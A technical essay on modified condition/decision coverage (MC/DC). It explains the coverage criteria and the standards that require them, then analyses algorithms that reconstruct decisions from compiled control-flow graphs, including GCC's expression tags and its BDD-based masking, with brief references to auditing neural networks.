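# Recovering decisions from compiled branches, and what MC/DC coverage teaches about auditing neural networks

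## Conditions, decisions and test coverage

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is a criterion for how thoroughly tests exercise a program's logic. Aviation authorities require it for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, and the car and space industries use it too. When a program combines several true-or-false conditions into one decision, such as "the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is idle", the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself.

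Compilers make this evidence harder to collect. When a compiler translates a program into machine instructions, it splits each combined expression into separate jumps, so a tool that works on the compiled program must first reconstruct the expressions. The problem is harder for neural networks. Their outputs may also depend on internal conditions of some kind, but no programmer wrote those conditions down, so an auditor has no source text to check a reconstruction against.

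### A three-line program

```
x = 0;
if (a && b) x = 1;
return x;
```

In the expression `a && b`, the symbol `&&` means AND, and `a` and `b` are variables that hold true or false. Each variable is a *condition*, which is a true-or-false expression that contains no AND or OR. Comparisons such as `speed > 80` are also conditions, and so is NOT `a`. The expression `a && b` is a *decision*, which is a whole true-or-false expression, made of one or more conditions, whose outcome the program acts on.

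A condition that occurs twice in a decision counts twice, so (a AND b) OR (a AND c) has four conditions but only three variables. A decision also doesn't have to be at a branch. The line `x = a && b` contains the same decision as the `if` above. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (Zaeske, Albini and colleagues, 2024) reports that some developers had counted only decisions at branch points, and that an international group of certification authorities rejected that reading because it weakens the criterion.

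C and many other languages use *short-circuit evaluation*. In `a && b`, the computer evaluates `a` first and skips `b` if `a` is false, because the AND must then be false. With OR, it skips the right side if the left is true. During a run, a condition can therefore be true, false or not evaluated. Weiss and Schulz (2026), in *Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization*, write the possible histories of a two-condition AND as [F, –], [T, F] and [T, T].

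A compiler represents a program as a *control-flow graph*, which consists of points in the code joined by the steps execution can take between them. In the graph of the program above, `x = 0` leads to `a`. If `a` is true, execution goes to `b`; if it is false, execution goes to `return x`. If `b` is true, execution goes to `x = 1`; if it is false, execution goes to the same `return x`. The graph includes both conditions as separate points but doesn't mark them as parts of one decision. In *Annotating Control-Flow Graphs for Formalized Test Coverage Criteria*, Kauffman, Moreno and Fischmeister (2024) identify this missing information as the obstacle to defining coverage on such graphs.

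### The ladder of criteria

Testers of safety-critical software derive their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code's structure those tests exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) defines six criteria for this measurement and gives example tests for most of them, using the decision A OR B. The table covers all six for the decision a AND b. TF stands for a test with a true and b false.

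| Criterion | What the tests must do | Enough for a AND b | Wrong code that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | run every statement | TT | a OR b |
| Decision | give every decision both outcomes | TT, FT | a |
| Condition | give every condition both values | TF, FT | always false |
| Condition/decision | do both of the above | TT, FF | a OR b |
| MC/DC | also show that each condition affects the outcome independently | TT, TF, FT | a equals b |
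| Multiple-condition | run every combination of values | TT, TF, FT, FF | none |

In the third row, tests TF and FT achieve condition coverage because `a` and `b` each take both values. But the AND is false in both tests, so they fail decision coverage. The statement `x = 1` never runs, so they fail even statement coverage.

That argument assumes an AND that evaluates both sides. With the short-circuit `&&`, test FT never evaluates `b`. If the tester counts only evaluated values, condition coverage requires a test that evaluates `b` as true. This can happen only when `a` is also true, which makes the decision true. Condition coverage therefore implies decision coverage in this case.

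Multiple-condition coverage detects any error in a decision's logic, but n independent conditions need 2ⁿ tests. In an exercise set by Hayhurst and colleagues, testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations of 36 inputs takes almost 22 years at 100 tests a second. For *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage*, Chilenski (2001) extracted 20,256 logical expressions from five airborne systems of the highest criticality. The largest, an outlier, had 76 conditions, but 16,491 of the expressions had only one. MC/DC requires more than decision coverage only for the other 3,765.

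### The four requirements, worked through

A set of tests satisfies MC/DC if:

- it uses every entry and exit point of the program at least once;
- every decision takes both outcomes;
- every condition takes both values;
- each condition independently affects the outcome of its decision.

Under the aviation standard DO-178B, a tester shows that a condition meets the last requirement, independence, by "varying just that condition while holding fixed all other possible conditions". This takes two test runs, called an *independence pair*, between which both the condition's value and the decision's outcome change.

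Comar, Guitton and colleagues, in *Formalization and Comparison of MCDC and Object Branch Coverage Criteria*, use the decision (C1 AND C2) OR C3 as their example, and four tests are enough for it:

| Test | C1 | C2 | C3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | T | T | F | true |
| TFT | T | F | T | true |
| TFF | T | F | F | false |
| FTF | F | T | F | false |

The pair for C1 is TTF and FTF, where C2 stays true, C3 stays false, and the outcome matches C1. The pair for C2 is TTF and TFF, and the pair for C3 is TFT and TFF. These pairs need only four tests in total, because C1 and C2 share TTF, and C2 and C3 share TFF. This sharing means the number of tests can grow linearly with the number of conditions instead of doubling with each new one.

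Short-circuit evaluation makes coverage harder to check. In test TTF the computer stops after C2, and in FTF it skips C2 and goes straight to C3. A monitor that records only the conditions the computer evaluated gets TT– for the first and F–F for the second. The record doesn't show that C2 and C3 kept the same values, so the pair for C1 fails a literal reading of the standard. Comar and colleagues still accept the pair, on the grounds that a condition the computer never evaluated cannot have influenced the result.

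### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

The literal reading is called *unique-cause* MC/DC, and it allows only the condition of interest to differ between the two tests of a pair. *Masking* MC/DC also allows other conditions to differ, as long as they have no influence on the change in outcome. A condition is masked in a run if other conditions already settle the outcome, so that flipping its value would change nothing. A tool can use the structure of the decision to compute which conditions each run masks.

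In the same example, C3 decides the outcome whenever C1 AND C2 is false, which is the case for three combinations of C1 and C2 (TF, FT and FF). Unique-cause MC/DC requires the same combination in both tests, which gives three possible pairs. Masking MC/DC allows any of the three in each test, which gives nine. One of the additional pairs is TFT with FTF. C1 and C2 both change between these tests, but C1 AND C2 stays false, so only C3 can have changed the outcome.

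Masking matters most where conditions cannot vary separately. In `(a AND b) OR (a AND c)`, no test can change the first `a` without changing the second, so unique-cause MC/DC is impossible. Chilenski found such strong coupling in only 72 of the airborne expressions. An intermediate variant permits masking only for coupled conditions.

The variants also differ in the minimum number of tests they require. For N conditions that each occur once, Chilenski derives a minimum of N + 1 for unique-cause MC/DC, because the first condition needs two tests and each later condition needs at least one more. For masking MC/DC the minimum is 2√N, rounded up. Each independence pair combines a test with a true outcome and a test with a false outcome, and can demonstrate only one condition. With t true-outcome tests and f false-outcome tests there are t × f possible pairs, so t × f must be at least N, and the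 total t + f is smallest when t and f are as close to equal as possible.

| Conditions | Unique-cause: N + 1 | Masking: 2√N, rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 (from 3.46) |
| 9 | 10 | 6 |

These are lower bounds, and a particular decision may need more tests. Six tests are enough for nine conditions when the decision is an OR of three groups, each an AND of three conditions. Each of the first three tests makes a different group true and the other two false. The fourth test makes only the first condition in each group false, the fifth only the second, and the sixth only the third. Pairing any of the first three tests with any of the last three isolates one condition, and the nine pairs cover all nine conditions.

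To estimate how the number of tests affects the chance of catching a mistake, Chilenski modelled a mistake as the wrong true-or-false function in the code. The chance that M different tests expose it is close to 1 − 1/2ᴹ for large decisions. For nine conditions, ten tests give about 99.9 percent, six give about 98.4 percent, and two, the minimum for decision coverage, give 75 percent. The model ignores which tests are chosen and treats every wrong function as equally likely, which is surely untrue of programmers' mistakes. A second analysis, which injected faults into expressions according to fixed rules, partly avoids this problem, and the MC/DC variants again performed almost identically. Chilenski recommended masking MC/DC as the standard form.

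### Where the criterion comes from

MC/DC entered aviation practice in 1992 with DO-178B, according to maskray.me's *Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) and compiler implementations*. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994), by engineers at Boeing and Rockwell, is an early journal treatment. DO-178B sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could do. Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, requires MC/DC. Level B requires decision coverage, and level C requires statement coverage. The current edition, DO-178C, keeps these requirements for levels A and B.

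The automotive standard ISO 26262 is less strict. Its software part (ISO, 2018) lists MC/DC as "recommended" for safety integrity levels A to C and "highly recommended" for D, the highest level. A developer whose coverage falls short may add tests or justify the gap by other methods. NASA requires 100 percent MC/DC for all safety-critical components and reviews every exception. Its handbook page for that rule, *SWE-219*, also lists IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, among the standards that call for MC/DC. The list is imprecise, however, because it extends the DO-178B requirement to level B, which the standard itself does not.

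### What full coverage leaves open

A program with full MC/DC coverage can still be wrong, because coverage measures the tests. NASA's statement that full MC/DC "ensures errors in decision-making logic are caught and resolved" is therefore too strong. Suppose the requirement was "a and b and c" and the programmer forgot c. Tests TT, TF and FT satisfy MC/DC for the code as written, so measuring coverage won't reveal the missing condition. Only a test derived from the requirement can reveal it, which is why Hayhurst and colleagues insist on writing tests from requirements and then using coverage to find what those tests missed.

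MC/DC can also miss errors inside a condition. It treats `speed > 80` as a single true-or-false item, so tests at 50 and 100 can satisfy the criterion even if the programmer should have written `>=`. Comparisons of this kind made up about 32 percent of the conditions in Chilenski's airborne sample. Chilenski considers MC/DC most valuable as a check on the development process, because a condition that no requirements-based test has shown to matter often indicates an undocumented design choice.

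### Neural-network vocabulary

A neural network is a program that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another list of numbers, such as a score for each possible label. It works in stages, called *layers*, and each layer takes the output of earlier layers as its input. A simple layer consists of many units called *neurons*. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The result is the neuron's *activation*.

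One common rule is the *ReLU*, short for rectified linear unit, which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron might have weights 2 and −1 and constant −1. For inputs 3 and 1, the sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the activation is 4 and the neuron is on. For inputs 0 and 1, the sum is −2, so the activation is 0 and the neuron is off. An input's activation pattern is the list of which ReLU neurons are on and which are off for that input.

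Engineers choose the number of layers, the rule and the training procedure, but training sets the weights. It usually starts from random values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. A large network ends up with billions of weights. The finished file has no line like `if (a && b)` and no names for conditions, and nobody derived any particular weight from a requirement.

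## Reconstructing decisions from a control-flow graph

Once a compiler has determined where execution goes after each condition, it no longer needs the decision, so the control-flow graph contains the branches but not the `&&`.

A coverage tool has to recover which branching points belong to the same decision, because a graph with two branching points could contain one decision with two conditions or two decisions with one condition each. Formal definitions based on logic avoid this problem by starting from a true-or-false expression, so the decision is already given. Kauffman and colleagues start from the graph instead and draw a box around each group of branching points that appears to form a decision, leaving the original graph unchanged. They call the result a *control-flow decision graph*.

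### One entrance, two exits

The points of a graph are its *vertices* and the steps between them are its *edges*. The *successors* of a vertex are the vertices that its outgoing edges lead to. In this model no vertex has more than two outgoing edges, and a vertex with exactly two is a condition.

Only short-circuit operators spread a decision over several vertices. Operators that always evaluate both sides, such as Ada's plain `and`, create no branch between their operands, so an expression built from them fits in a single vertex. The method then counts one condition where MC/DC counts two or more.

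Kauffman and colleagues prove two lemmas about the shape of short-circuit decisions. A decision has exactly two successors, because its outcome is true or false and execution continues at one place for each. It also has a single entry vertex, because evaluation always begins with the first condition. Only a `goto` to a label inside the expression could enter the decision anywhere else, and the language doesn't allow a label there.

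The main theorem is that if a decision contains no extra vertices, every condition in it shares a successor with the decision as a whole. For example, a false `a` in `a && b` leads directly to where the program goes when the whole decision is false, and a true `a` in `a || b` leads directly to where it goes when the whole decision is true.

The theorem doesn't hold for every decision, however, and the paper's own example is an exception. In (a AND b) OR c, the edges are as follows, where T and F are the places where the program continues after a true and a false decision:

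| Condition | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | c |
| b | T | c |
| c | T | F |

Both successors of `a` are inside the decision, so `a` shares no successor with the decision. Neither value of `a` determines the outcome by itself. If `a` is false, `c` may still make the decision true.

The proof wrongly assumes that every decision is a single condition followed by an operator and a smaller decision. `a OR (b AND c)` has this form, so its first condition can lead only to the start of the smaller decision or to an exit. `(a AND b) OR c` doesn't have this form. Under the proof's assumption, its edge from `a` to `c` would be invalid because it is a second entrance into the remaining conditions, `b` and `c`. But `b` and `c` without `a` are not a decision in the source, so they can have more than one entrance.

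In the example, `a` and `b` do share a successor, `c`. The merging algorithm can use this weaker property.

### The merging algorithm

The algorithm starts with each condition in its own group. It goes through a condition's successors, and whenever one is an unvisited condition, it recursively processes that successor before continuing. The recursion runs to the end of the expression, and the algorithm merges groups on the way back.

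To decide whether to merge two groups, where the first leads to the second, the algorithm takes the successors of the first group and removes the vertex it has just followed. If any remaining vertex is also a successor of the second group, the algorithm merges the two groups.

On (a AND b) OR c, the run goes like this:

1. The algorithm goes from `a` to `b` and from `b` to `c`. The successors of `c` are T and F. Neither is a condition, so it returns to `b` with the set {T, F}.
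2. The successors of `b` are `c` and T. Without `c`, only T remains, and T is in {T, F}. The algorithm merges `b` and `c`, then returns to `a`.
3. The successors of `a` are `b` and `c`. Without `b`, only `c` remains. The group {b, c} has the successors `c`, T and F, because `b` leads to `c`. Both sets contain `c`, so the algorithm merges all three conditions.

The paper is inconsistent about what counts as a group's successors in step 3. The pseudocode includes all the successors of the group's members, even those inside the group. The accompanying explanation lists only T and F for {b, c} but still reports an overlap with what remains for `a`, when only `c` remains and there is no overlap. An implementation that followed the explanation would leave `a` outside the decision.

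The order of exploration also matters. The pseudocode loops over a set of successors without specifying an order, so it could go from `a` to `c` first. It would then compare {b} with {T, F}, find nothing in common and leave `a` and `c` apart. When it later reached `b`, it would skip `c` as already visited and never compare `b` with `c`. Finally, it would merge `a` with `b` because both lead to `c`. The output would be two decisions, {a, b} and {c}, for a single expression in the source.

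The paper's completeness proof doesn't rule this out, because it relies on the theorem that fails here. Visiting conditions in the order the program evaluates them, so that `b` comes before `c`, fixes this example.

### Running time and extra vertices

Kauffman and colleagues show that the algorithm visits each vertex at most twice and follows edges only from vertices it is visiting. They conclude that the running time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

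The count excludes the group updates that follow each merge. The pseudocode updates the group of every member, so an AND of n conditions takes 2 + 3 + … + n updates. For the 76-condition expression that Chilenski found in airborne software, that is 2,925 updates, which is trivial for a computer. A standard data structure for merging sets would avoid most of them.

The assumption that a decision contains no extra vertices causes more trouble. An extra vertex is one that lies between two conditions of the same decision but is not itself a condition. Suppose the compiler puts such a vertex, n, on the edge from `a` to `b` in `a && b`. The successors of `a` are then n and the false exit. Because n has only one outgoing edge, the algorithm doesn't treat it as a condition and stops following that path. It therefore never compares `a` with `b` and reports two decisions instead of one.

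This happens in practice with Clang, a widely used C and C++ compiler. Clang adds vertices to loops to separate the *guard*, which checks whether to enter the loop, from the *latch*, which jumps back for another iteration. Kauffman and colleagues found that their tool does not properly merge the conditions of these loops. GCC, the other compiler they tried, builds loops without these vertices, and the tool correctly boxed a loop that continues while either of two conditions is true.

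The tool, cfg2cfdg, is a Python program that reads the graph files both compilers can write and adds the boxes. The paper illustrates it with part of one graph from each compiler. The Clang graph includes a decision of the form p OR (q AND r), which satisfies the theorem. The paper doesn't measure how often the boxes match the decisions in real source code.

### Coverage criteria as formulas

With the boxes in place, a coverage criterion can be stated in terms of edges. Kauffman and colleagues define a *run* as the sequence of edges the program takes during one test. Statement coverage, for example, requires every vertex to be an endpoint of an edge in at least one run. A tool can check this directly, without interpreting the prose of a standard.

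The paper defines MC/DC using five of its numbered conditions. In this table, a numbered "condition" is one of the paper's formulas, and D is a decision in the graph.

| Formula | Requirement as printed |
|---|---|
| Condition 2 | For every D, there is a run r containing two edges that leave D for different vertices. |
| Condition 3 | For every condition v in D, there is a run r containing both edges from v. |
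| Condition 6 | Every entry vertex of the program appears in some run. |
| Condition 7 | Every exit vertex of the program appears in some run. |
| Condition 8 | For every condition v in D, there are runs r₁ and r₂ that take different edges from v and the same edges from all other conditions in D. Some vertex o in D leads to x₁ in r₁ and to x₂ in r₂, and {x₁, x₂} is the set of successors of D. |

The three-line program with `if (a && b) x = 1;` is small enough to test these formulas by hand. Its three possible runs take these edges:

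| Values | Edges taken inside or out of the decision |
|---|---|
| a true, b true | a → b, b → x = 1 |
| a true, b false | a → b, b → return |
| a false | a → return |

A tester who has run all three tests has shown everything that can be shown about this decision. The tests satisfy MC/DC but not the formulas.

Condition 2 fails because it requires a single run to take both exits. The program evaluates the decision once per test, so each run takes only one exit. Condition 3 fails similarly because no run takes both edges from `a`. The captions above the formulas use the plural "test cases", so Kauffman and colleagues evidently meant to allow a separate run for each edge. The formulas should read "there are runs r₁ and r₂", as in Condition 8.

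Condition 8 has a deeper problem because no pair of runs can satisfy it for `a`. Its formula requires the two runs to agree on all edges from the other conditions, which normally keeps `b` fixed. But one run must have `a` false, and short-circuiting leaves that run with no edge from `b`. Every run with `a` true has an edge from `b`, so the two runs can never agree.

Even without that comparison, `a` would fail. Condition 8 requires a single vertex o to take both exits, but the program leaves the decision from `a` in the run with `a` false and from `b` in the run with both true.

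The last problem affects `b` too. Under the printed definition, the decision {a, b} has three successors, `b`, `x = 1` and `return x`, but {x₁, x₂} has at most two elements. The paper uses the same function in condition 8, which requires counting only vertices outside the decision, and in step 3 of the merging algorithm, which requires also counting vertices inside it.

Loops cause the opposite error. Suppose Condition 8 counts only outside successors, and a program evaluates (a AND b) OR c three times in a loop during a single test:

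| Pass | a | b | c | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | not evaluated | true |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | not evaluated | false | false |

This one run contains all six edges of the decision, two from each condition. Condition 8 doesn't require r₁ and r₂ to be different runs, so a tool can use this run for both. They then match on everything else, and `c` leads to both exits, so all three conditions satisfy the formula. But the tests haven't shown that `b` affects the outcome. The only pass in which `b` is false still has a true outcome, so `b` has no independence pair.

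A working version of the formulas needs these changes:

- Compare single evaluations of a decision, even when one run contains several.
- In Conditions 2 and 3, allow a separate evaluation for each edge.
- In Condition 8, count only successors outside the decision and allow the two evaluations to leave it from different vertices.
- Require the other conditions to agree only where both evaluations reached them.

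With these changes, the pair for `a` in `a && b` is the evaluation with both conditions true and the evaluation with `a` false. Their outcomes differ, and `a` is the only condition that appears in both evaluations.

The last change is close to the standard's literal rule. In the example, setting the skipped `b` to true in the second test gives the textbook pair of TT and FT. This fails only where the conditions can't vary separately. The repaired formula is still stricter than masking MC/DC, since it rejects a pair in which another condition is evaluated in both tests and has different values, even if the difference doesn't influence the outcome.

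Condition 4 is meant to express multiple-condition coverage, but it has a separate fault in that it requires one pair per condition rather than all combinations. Even after the same repairs, a tester could satisfy it by covering four of the five possible ways to evaluate (a AND b) OR c, leaving out the one where `a` is false and `c` is true.

None of these errors affects the boxes that cfg2cfdg draws, because the tool implements only the merging algorithm. They do matter to anyone who wants to compute coverage from those boxes.

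### Two programs with one graph

Mistakes in a proof or a formula can be fixed. The following pair of programs is a problem for any method that uses only the shape of the graph:

```
if (a && b && c)
    x = 1;
```

```
if (a)
    if (b)
        if (c)
            x = 1;
```

Both programs evaluate `a`, then `b`, then `c`, and continue after the `if` at the first false value. They run `x = 1` only when all three are true. Their control-flow graphs are identical, even though the first program's source contains one decision with three conditions and the second's contains three decisions with one condition each.

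The merging algorithm puts all three conditions into one box for both programs. For instance, one edge from `b` leads to `c` and the other leads past the `if`, where a false `c` also leads, so the algorithm merges `b` and `c` because they share a successor. This is correct for the first program, but in the second it creates a decision that the programmer never wrote.

The paper's soundness proof doesn't exclude this outcome. It shows that merging two groups yields a group with one entrance and two exits. Such a group behaves like a decision, but the source may not contain one. Kauffman and colleagues call their algorithm correct because the groups it finds have this shape, not because they match the source. No algorithm could guarantee a match here from the graph alone. The two programs have the same graph, so a deterministic method must give the same output for both and will be wrong about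 one of them. Running the programs doesn't help, since they behave identically. The same ambiguity arises with structures recovered from neural networks.

Fidelity to the source matters because the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts coverage of compiled code only when the developer shows that it is equivalent to coverage of the source. Kauffman and colleagues conclude from this that the source must define what counts as a decision.

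For this pair, the practical damage is small because both readings require the same four tests: all true, `a` false, only `b` false, and only `c` false. The readings differ only while testing is incomplete. After one test with only `c` false, three of the six outcomes are covered under the three-decision reading (`a` true, `b` true and `c` false). Under the one-decision reading, only `c` false is covered, because a false `c` determines the result whatever `a` and `b` are.

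Adding `else` clauses can remove the ambiguity. If the outer `if` has an `else` that sets x to 3 and the middle one has an `else` that sets x to 2, the program branches to different places when `a` is false and when `b` is false. The conditions then share no successors, so the algorithm treats them as separate decisions. A single `if (a && b && c)` cannot produce this graph because it can have only one `else`.

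### How GCC moved from shape to tags

Jørgen Kvalsvik ran into this problem while adding MC/DC measurement to GCC and its coverage tool, gcov. According to maskray.me, Kvalsvik posted the first version of the patch in March 2022 and the ninth in December 2023. The sixth version, from October 2023, still grouped conditions by shape.

Kvalsvik (2023) documents the counterexample in the description of that version, *Add condition coverage profiling*. He notes there that GCC builds the same graph for the `&&` program and the nested ifs, and that gcov will report both as three-term expressions. The report on the nested ifs gives "conditions covered 6/6" for the whole construct. Kvalsvik expected users to tolerate this as a minor rewriting of equivalent code and left improvements for later.

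A tool could instead treat every branch as its own decision, which would fit the graph equally well. It would then be right about the nested ifs but wrong about the `&&`. Kvalsvik considered this the more severe error because it would break the masking calculation for real multi-condition decisions. For example, the three passes through `(a AND b) OR c` take every branch, so they would give full coverage if each condition were its own decision, yet they never show that `b` affects the outcome. Splitting a decision can therefore hide a missing test, while merging the nested ifs at worst gives the tester an odd report.

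GCC's method in version 6 differs from the merging algorithm:

1. Start at a condition and collect every condition reachable from it through true and false edges. This may collect too much, since the body of an `if` can begin with another condition.
2. List the vertices just outside the collection. If there are exactly two, they are the exits and the collection is the decision.
3. Otherwise, keep only the conditions from which execution can reach all the listed vertices, and return to step 2.

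For `(a AND b) OR c`, step 1 collects all three conditions, the outside vertices are T and F, and the method stops. The method doesn't require `a` to share an exit with the decision, so it handles this case, where the theorem fails. For an `if (a)` whose body is an `if (b)`, each with its own `else`, the first list of outside vertices has three entries. Only `a` can reach all of them, so the method drops `b`. The new list contains `b` and the outer `else`, and `a` becomes a decision by itself.

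Kvalsvik notes in code comments that most expressions need only a step or two, but that the walk may find (a OR b) AND c in the order a, c, b. GCC therefore sorts the conditions afterwards to put left operands before right ones. The edge that goes from a directly to c, skipping b, is the same kind that makes the merging algorithm sensitive to order.

GCC also had to handle extra vertices, such as the one that the function call in `x || can_throw(y)` adds between the two conditions. Version 6 skips a chain of such vertices if the chain has one entry and one exit and ends at a condition. But the body of an `if` can have the same shape when a statement comes before a second condition, so GCC has to distinguish statements in the body from those that belong to the expression.

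Function calls with decisions in their arguments made grouping by shape unworkable. Kvalsvik (2023), in *Add condition coverage (MC/DC)*, the seventh version of the patch, gives the example `a && fn (b && c) && d`. It contains two decisions. One consists of `a`, the result of the call, and `d`, and the other is the argument, `b && c`. In the graph, a true `a` leads to the argument's evaluation, then to the call, then to another branch. Kvalsvik could not find a way to distinguish this from an `if (a)` with a body. This case, not the nested ifs, led Kvalsvik to abandon the approach about six weeks after version 6.

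Version 7 takes the information from an earlier stage of compilation. GCC first represents the source as a tree, in which `a && b && c` is still a single expression with AND nodes. It then breaks the tree into simple statements and jumps, a step called *gimplification*. During this step, version 7 assigns an arbitrary number to each expression and tags every conditional jump made from the expression with that number. The later coverage stage groups jumps with the same number into one decision.

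Nested ifs come from separate expressions, so they get separate numbers. A test in version 7 runs the three nested ifs without `else` and checks that GCC reports three decisions, each with both outcomes covered. Another test has three ifs that all jump to the same label when true, which gives them the same shape as `a || b || c`, and GCC must again report three decisions. For `a && b && id (c && d) && e`, where `id` is a function that returns its argument, GCC should report four conditions for the outer decision and two for the inner one.

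The tag replaces only the grouping. GCC still uses the graph to work out which conditions mattered in a run, as the next section explains. The next version, version 8 of *Add condition coverage (MC/DC)* (Kvalsvik, 2023), moved the tags into the vertices and made GCC use a tag only if its vertex still ends in a conditional jump, since optimization can remove or replace jumps.

The tag partly gives up an advantage of grouping by shape, which Kvalsvik had presented as independent of the programming language. Kvalsvik had tested that earlier method mainly on C and C++ and tried it by hand on D, Rust and Go. It failed for Go because that language's *front end*, the part of the compiler that reads the source, stores intermediate results in temporary variables. The tag also depends on the front end. According to another version of the patch on GCC's mailing list, it works well for front ends that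 build trees of ANDs and ORs. If a front end has already broken an expression into separate conditional statements, each one reaches gimplification without a tag. The code in version 7 then gives each a new number, so GCC counts every condition as its own decision, which Kvalsvik had considered the more severe error.

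## Which conditions mattered in a given run

After a tool has identified which branches belong to a decision, it can record which conditions the program evaluated in each run. This record isn't enough for MC/DC, because programs often evaluate conditions that don't affect the decision's outcome.

If `a` is false and `b` is true in `a || b`, the computer evaluates both, and the result is true. The result would have been the same if `a` had been true, so `b` masks `a` even though the computer evaluated `a` first. Short-circuit evaluation doesn't reveal this kind of masking, because it only skips conditions further to the right.

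*Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) gives a simple test for masking. AND and OR give the same result in either order, so an evaluated condition is masked if evaluating the decision from right to left would have skipped it. GCC 14, released in 2024, finds masked conditions by analysing the decision as a diagram.

### The masking table

A *binary decision diagram*, or BDD, is a graph that evaluates a true-or-false function by testing one condition at each node. Each node has one outgoing edge for true and one for false. Every path tests the conditions in the same order and ends at one of two *terminals*, 1 for true and 0 for false. The diagram contains no redundant tests or duplicate nodes.

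Compilers usually translate short-circuit expressions into branches with exactly this shape. GCC can therefore treat the decision's part of the control-flow graph as a BDD, once the expression tag has shown which branches to include. For ((x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4) AND x5), the edges are:

| Condition | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | x3 | x2 |
| x2 | x3 | 0 |
| x3 | x5 | x4 |
| x4 | x5 | 0 |
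| x5 | 1 | 0 |

More than one edge leads to each of x3, x5 and terminal 0. Where edges meet, different paths have produced the same result for some part of the expression. For example, x1 OR x2 is true on both edges into x3.

The algorithm uses these meeting points to find out what each edge masks:

1. Pick a node or terminal with at least two incoming edges, and two conditions that lead to it, one earlier in the expression than the other.
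2. Remove the meeting point and the earlier condition's other successor. These are the two exits of a subexpression that ends with the earlier condition.
3. Remove every condition that has no successors left, and repeat until there are none.
4. Record that the edge from the later condition to the meeting point masks all the conditions removed in step 3.

GCC does this for every such pair. For example, x2 and x4 both have an edge to terminal 0, and x2 is the earlier condition. The other successor of x2 is x3, so the algorithm removes 0 and x3. This leaves x2 without successors, so the algorithm removes it, and then removes x1 for the same reason. It stops there because x4 still leads to x5. The edge from x4 to 0 therefore masks x1 and x2. This matches the logic of the decision, which is false whenever x3 OR x4 is false, whatever x1 and x2 are.

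The complete masking table has four entries. In the last column, the leftmost bit stands for x1 and a 1 marks a masked condition.

| Edge | Masked conditions | Bitmask |
|---|---|---|
| x2 to x3 | x1 | 10000 |
| x4 to x5 | x3 | 00100 |
| x4 to 0 | x1, x2 | 11000 |
| x5 to 0 | x1, x2, x3, x4 | 11110 |

The algorithm doesn't need to distinguish ANDs from ORs. Swapping the two and negating every condition gives the same diagram with its labels exchanged, so the diagram's shape contains all the information it needs. Clang and the Green Hills compiler instead determine masking from the syntax of the expression.

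### One run, bit by bit

Suppose the input is 0 1 0 0 1, so only x2 and x5 are true. The program evaluates x1, x2, x3 and x4, then reaches terminal 0 without evaluating x5.

During the evaluation, the program keeps two rows of bits. Row t marks conditions that were true, and row f marks conditions that were false. GCC inserts a few instructions before each jump. For a false condition they are:

```
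t = t & ~mask;
f = f & ~mask;
f = f | bit;
```

The first two lines clear the bits of every condition that the edge masks. The last line sets the bit of the condition the program has just evaluated. If that condition is true, the last line updates t instead.

| Edge taken | Bitmask | t afterwards | f afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to x2 | 00000 | 00000 | 10000 |
| x2 to x3 | 10000 | 01000 | 00000 |
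| x3 to x4 | 00000 | 01000 | 00100 |
| x4 to 0 | 11000 | 00000 | 00110 |

At the terminal, the program merges both rows into permanent totals. For this run it counts only x3 = 0 and x4 = 0, whereas condition coverage would also have counted x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. Flipping the inputs by hand confirms this, since changing x1 or x2 leaves the decision false and changing x3 or x4 makes it true.

That last check relies on x5 being true. If x5 were false, changing x3 would make no difference, but the program would take the same path and GCC would give the same credit. GCC thus treats unevaluated conditions as Comar and colleagues do.

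The decision is fully covered when all ten bits in the permanent totals are set. A condition with both bits set has an independence pair, as maskray.me explains for an earlier tool with the same two-bit scheme. This is because, in a decision made of AND, OR and NOT where each condition occurs once, switching a given condition to true can only change the outcome in one direction. If that direction is towards true, every run that sets the condition's true bit has a true outcome, and every run that sets its false bit has a false outcome. Any run of the first kind forms a masking pair with any run of the second, so GCC doesn't have to record which runs set the bits.

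The rows have 32 or 64 bits, depending on the platform, which limits the number of conditions in a decision. Kvalsvik considers this a practical choice that rarely matters, but the 76-condition expression in Chilenski's airborne sample would not fit even in 64 bits.

### When taking every branch is enough

GCC measures coverage by adding instructions to the program. Comar and colleagues wanted to measure unmodified programs by running them in an emulator that records which way each machine branch goes. A chronological record grows with every branch the program executes, while a record of only whether each branch has gone both ways stays the same size however long the tests run. They therefore needed to know when the fixed-size record is sufficient for MC/DC.

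For a long time engineers assumed that it always was, provided the program used only short-circuit operators. Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, showed for the US Federal Aviation Administration that this is wrong for some decisions with three conditions. One of their examples is (A OR B) AND C. AdaCore's *Object/Source level metrics considerations*, part of the user guide for the coverage tool GNATcoverage, runs three tests on the same decision:

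| Test | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | not evaluated | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | not evaluated | false |
| 3 | false | true | false | false |

Each condition is true in some test and false in another, so the tests cover all six edges, and GNATcoverage reports 100 percent branch coverage. But for MC/DC, it reports that B "has no independent influence pair". B was false in test 2 and true in test 3, but the decision was false both times, because in test 3 a false C masked B. GCC's masks give the same result, marking five of the six condition values as covered, all except B being true. A fourth test with A false and both B and C true would cover it.

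Comar and colleagues proved that taking every edge of the diagram guarantees MC/DC if and only if the diagram is a tree, meaning that only one path leads from the first condition to any other condition. The terminals can have any number of incoming edges. In (A OR B) AND C, two paths lead to C, one directly from A and one through B, so the diagram isn't a tree.

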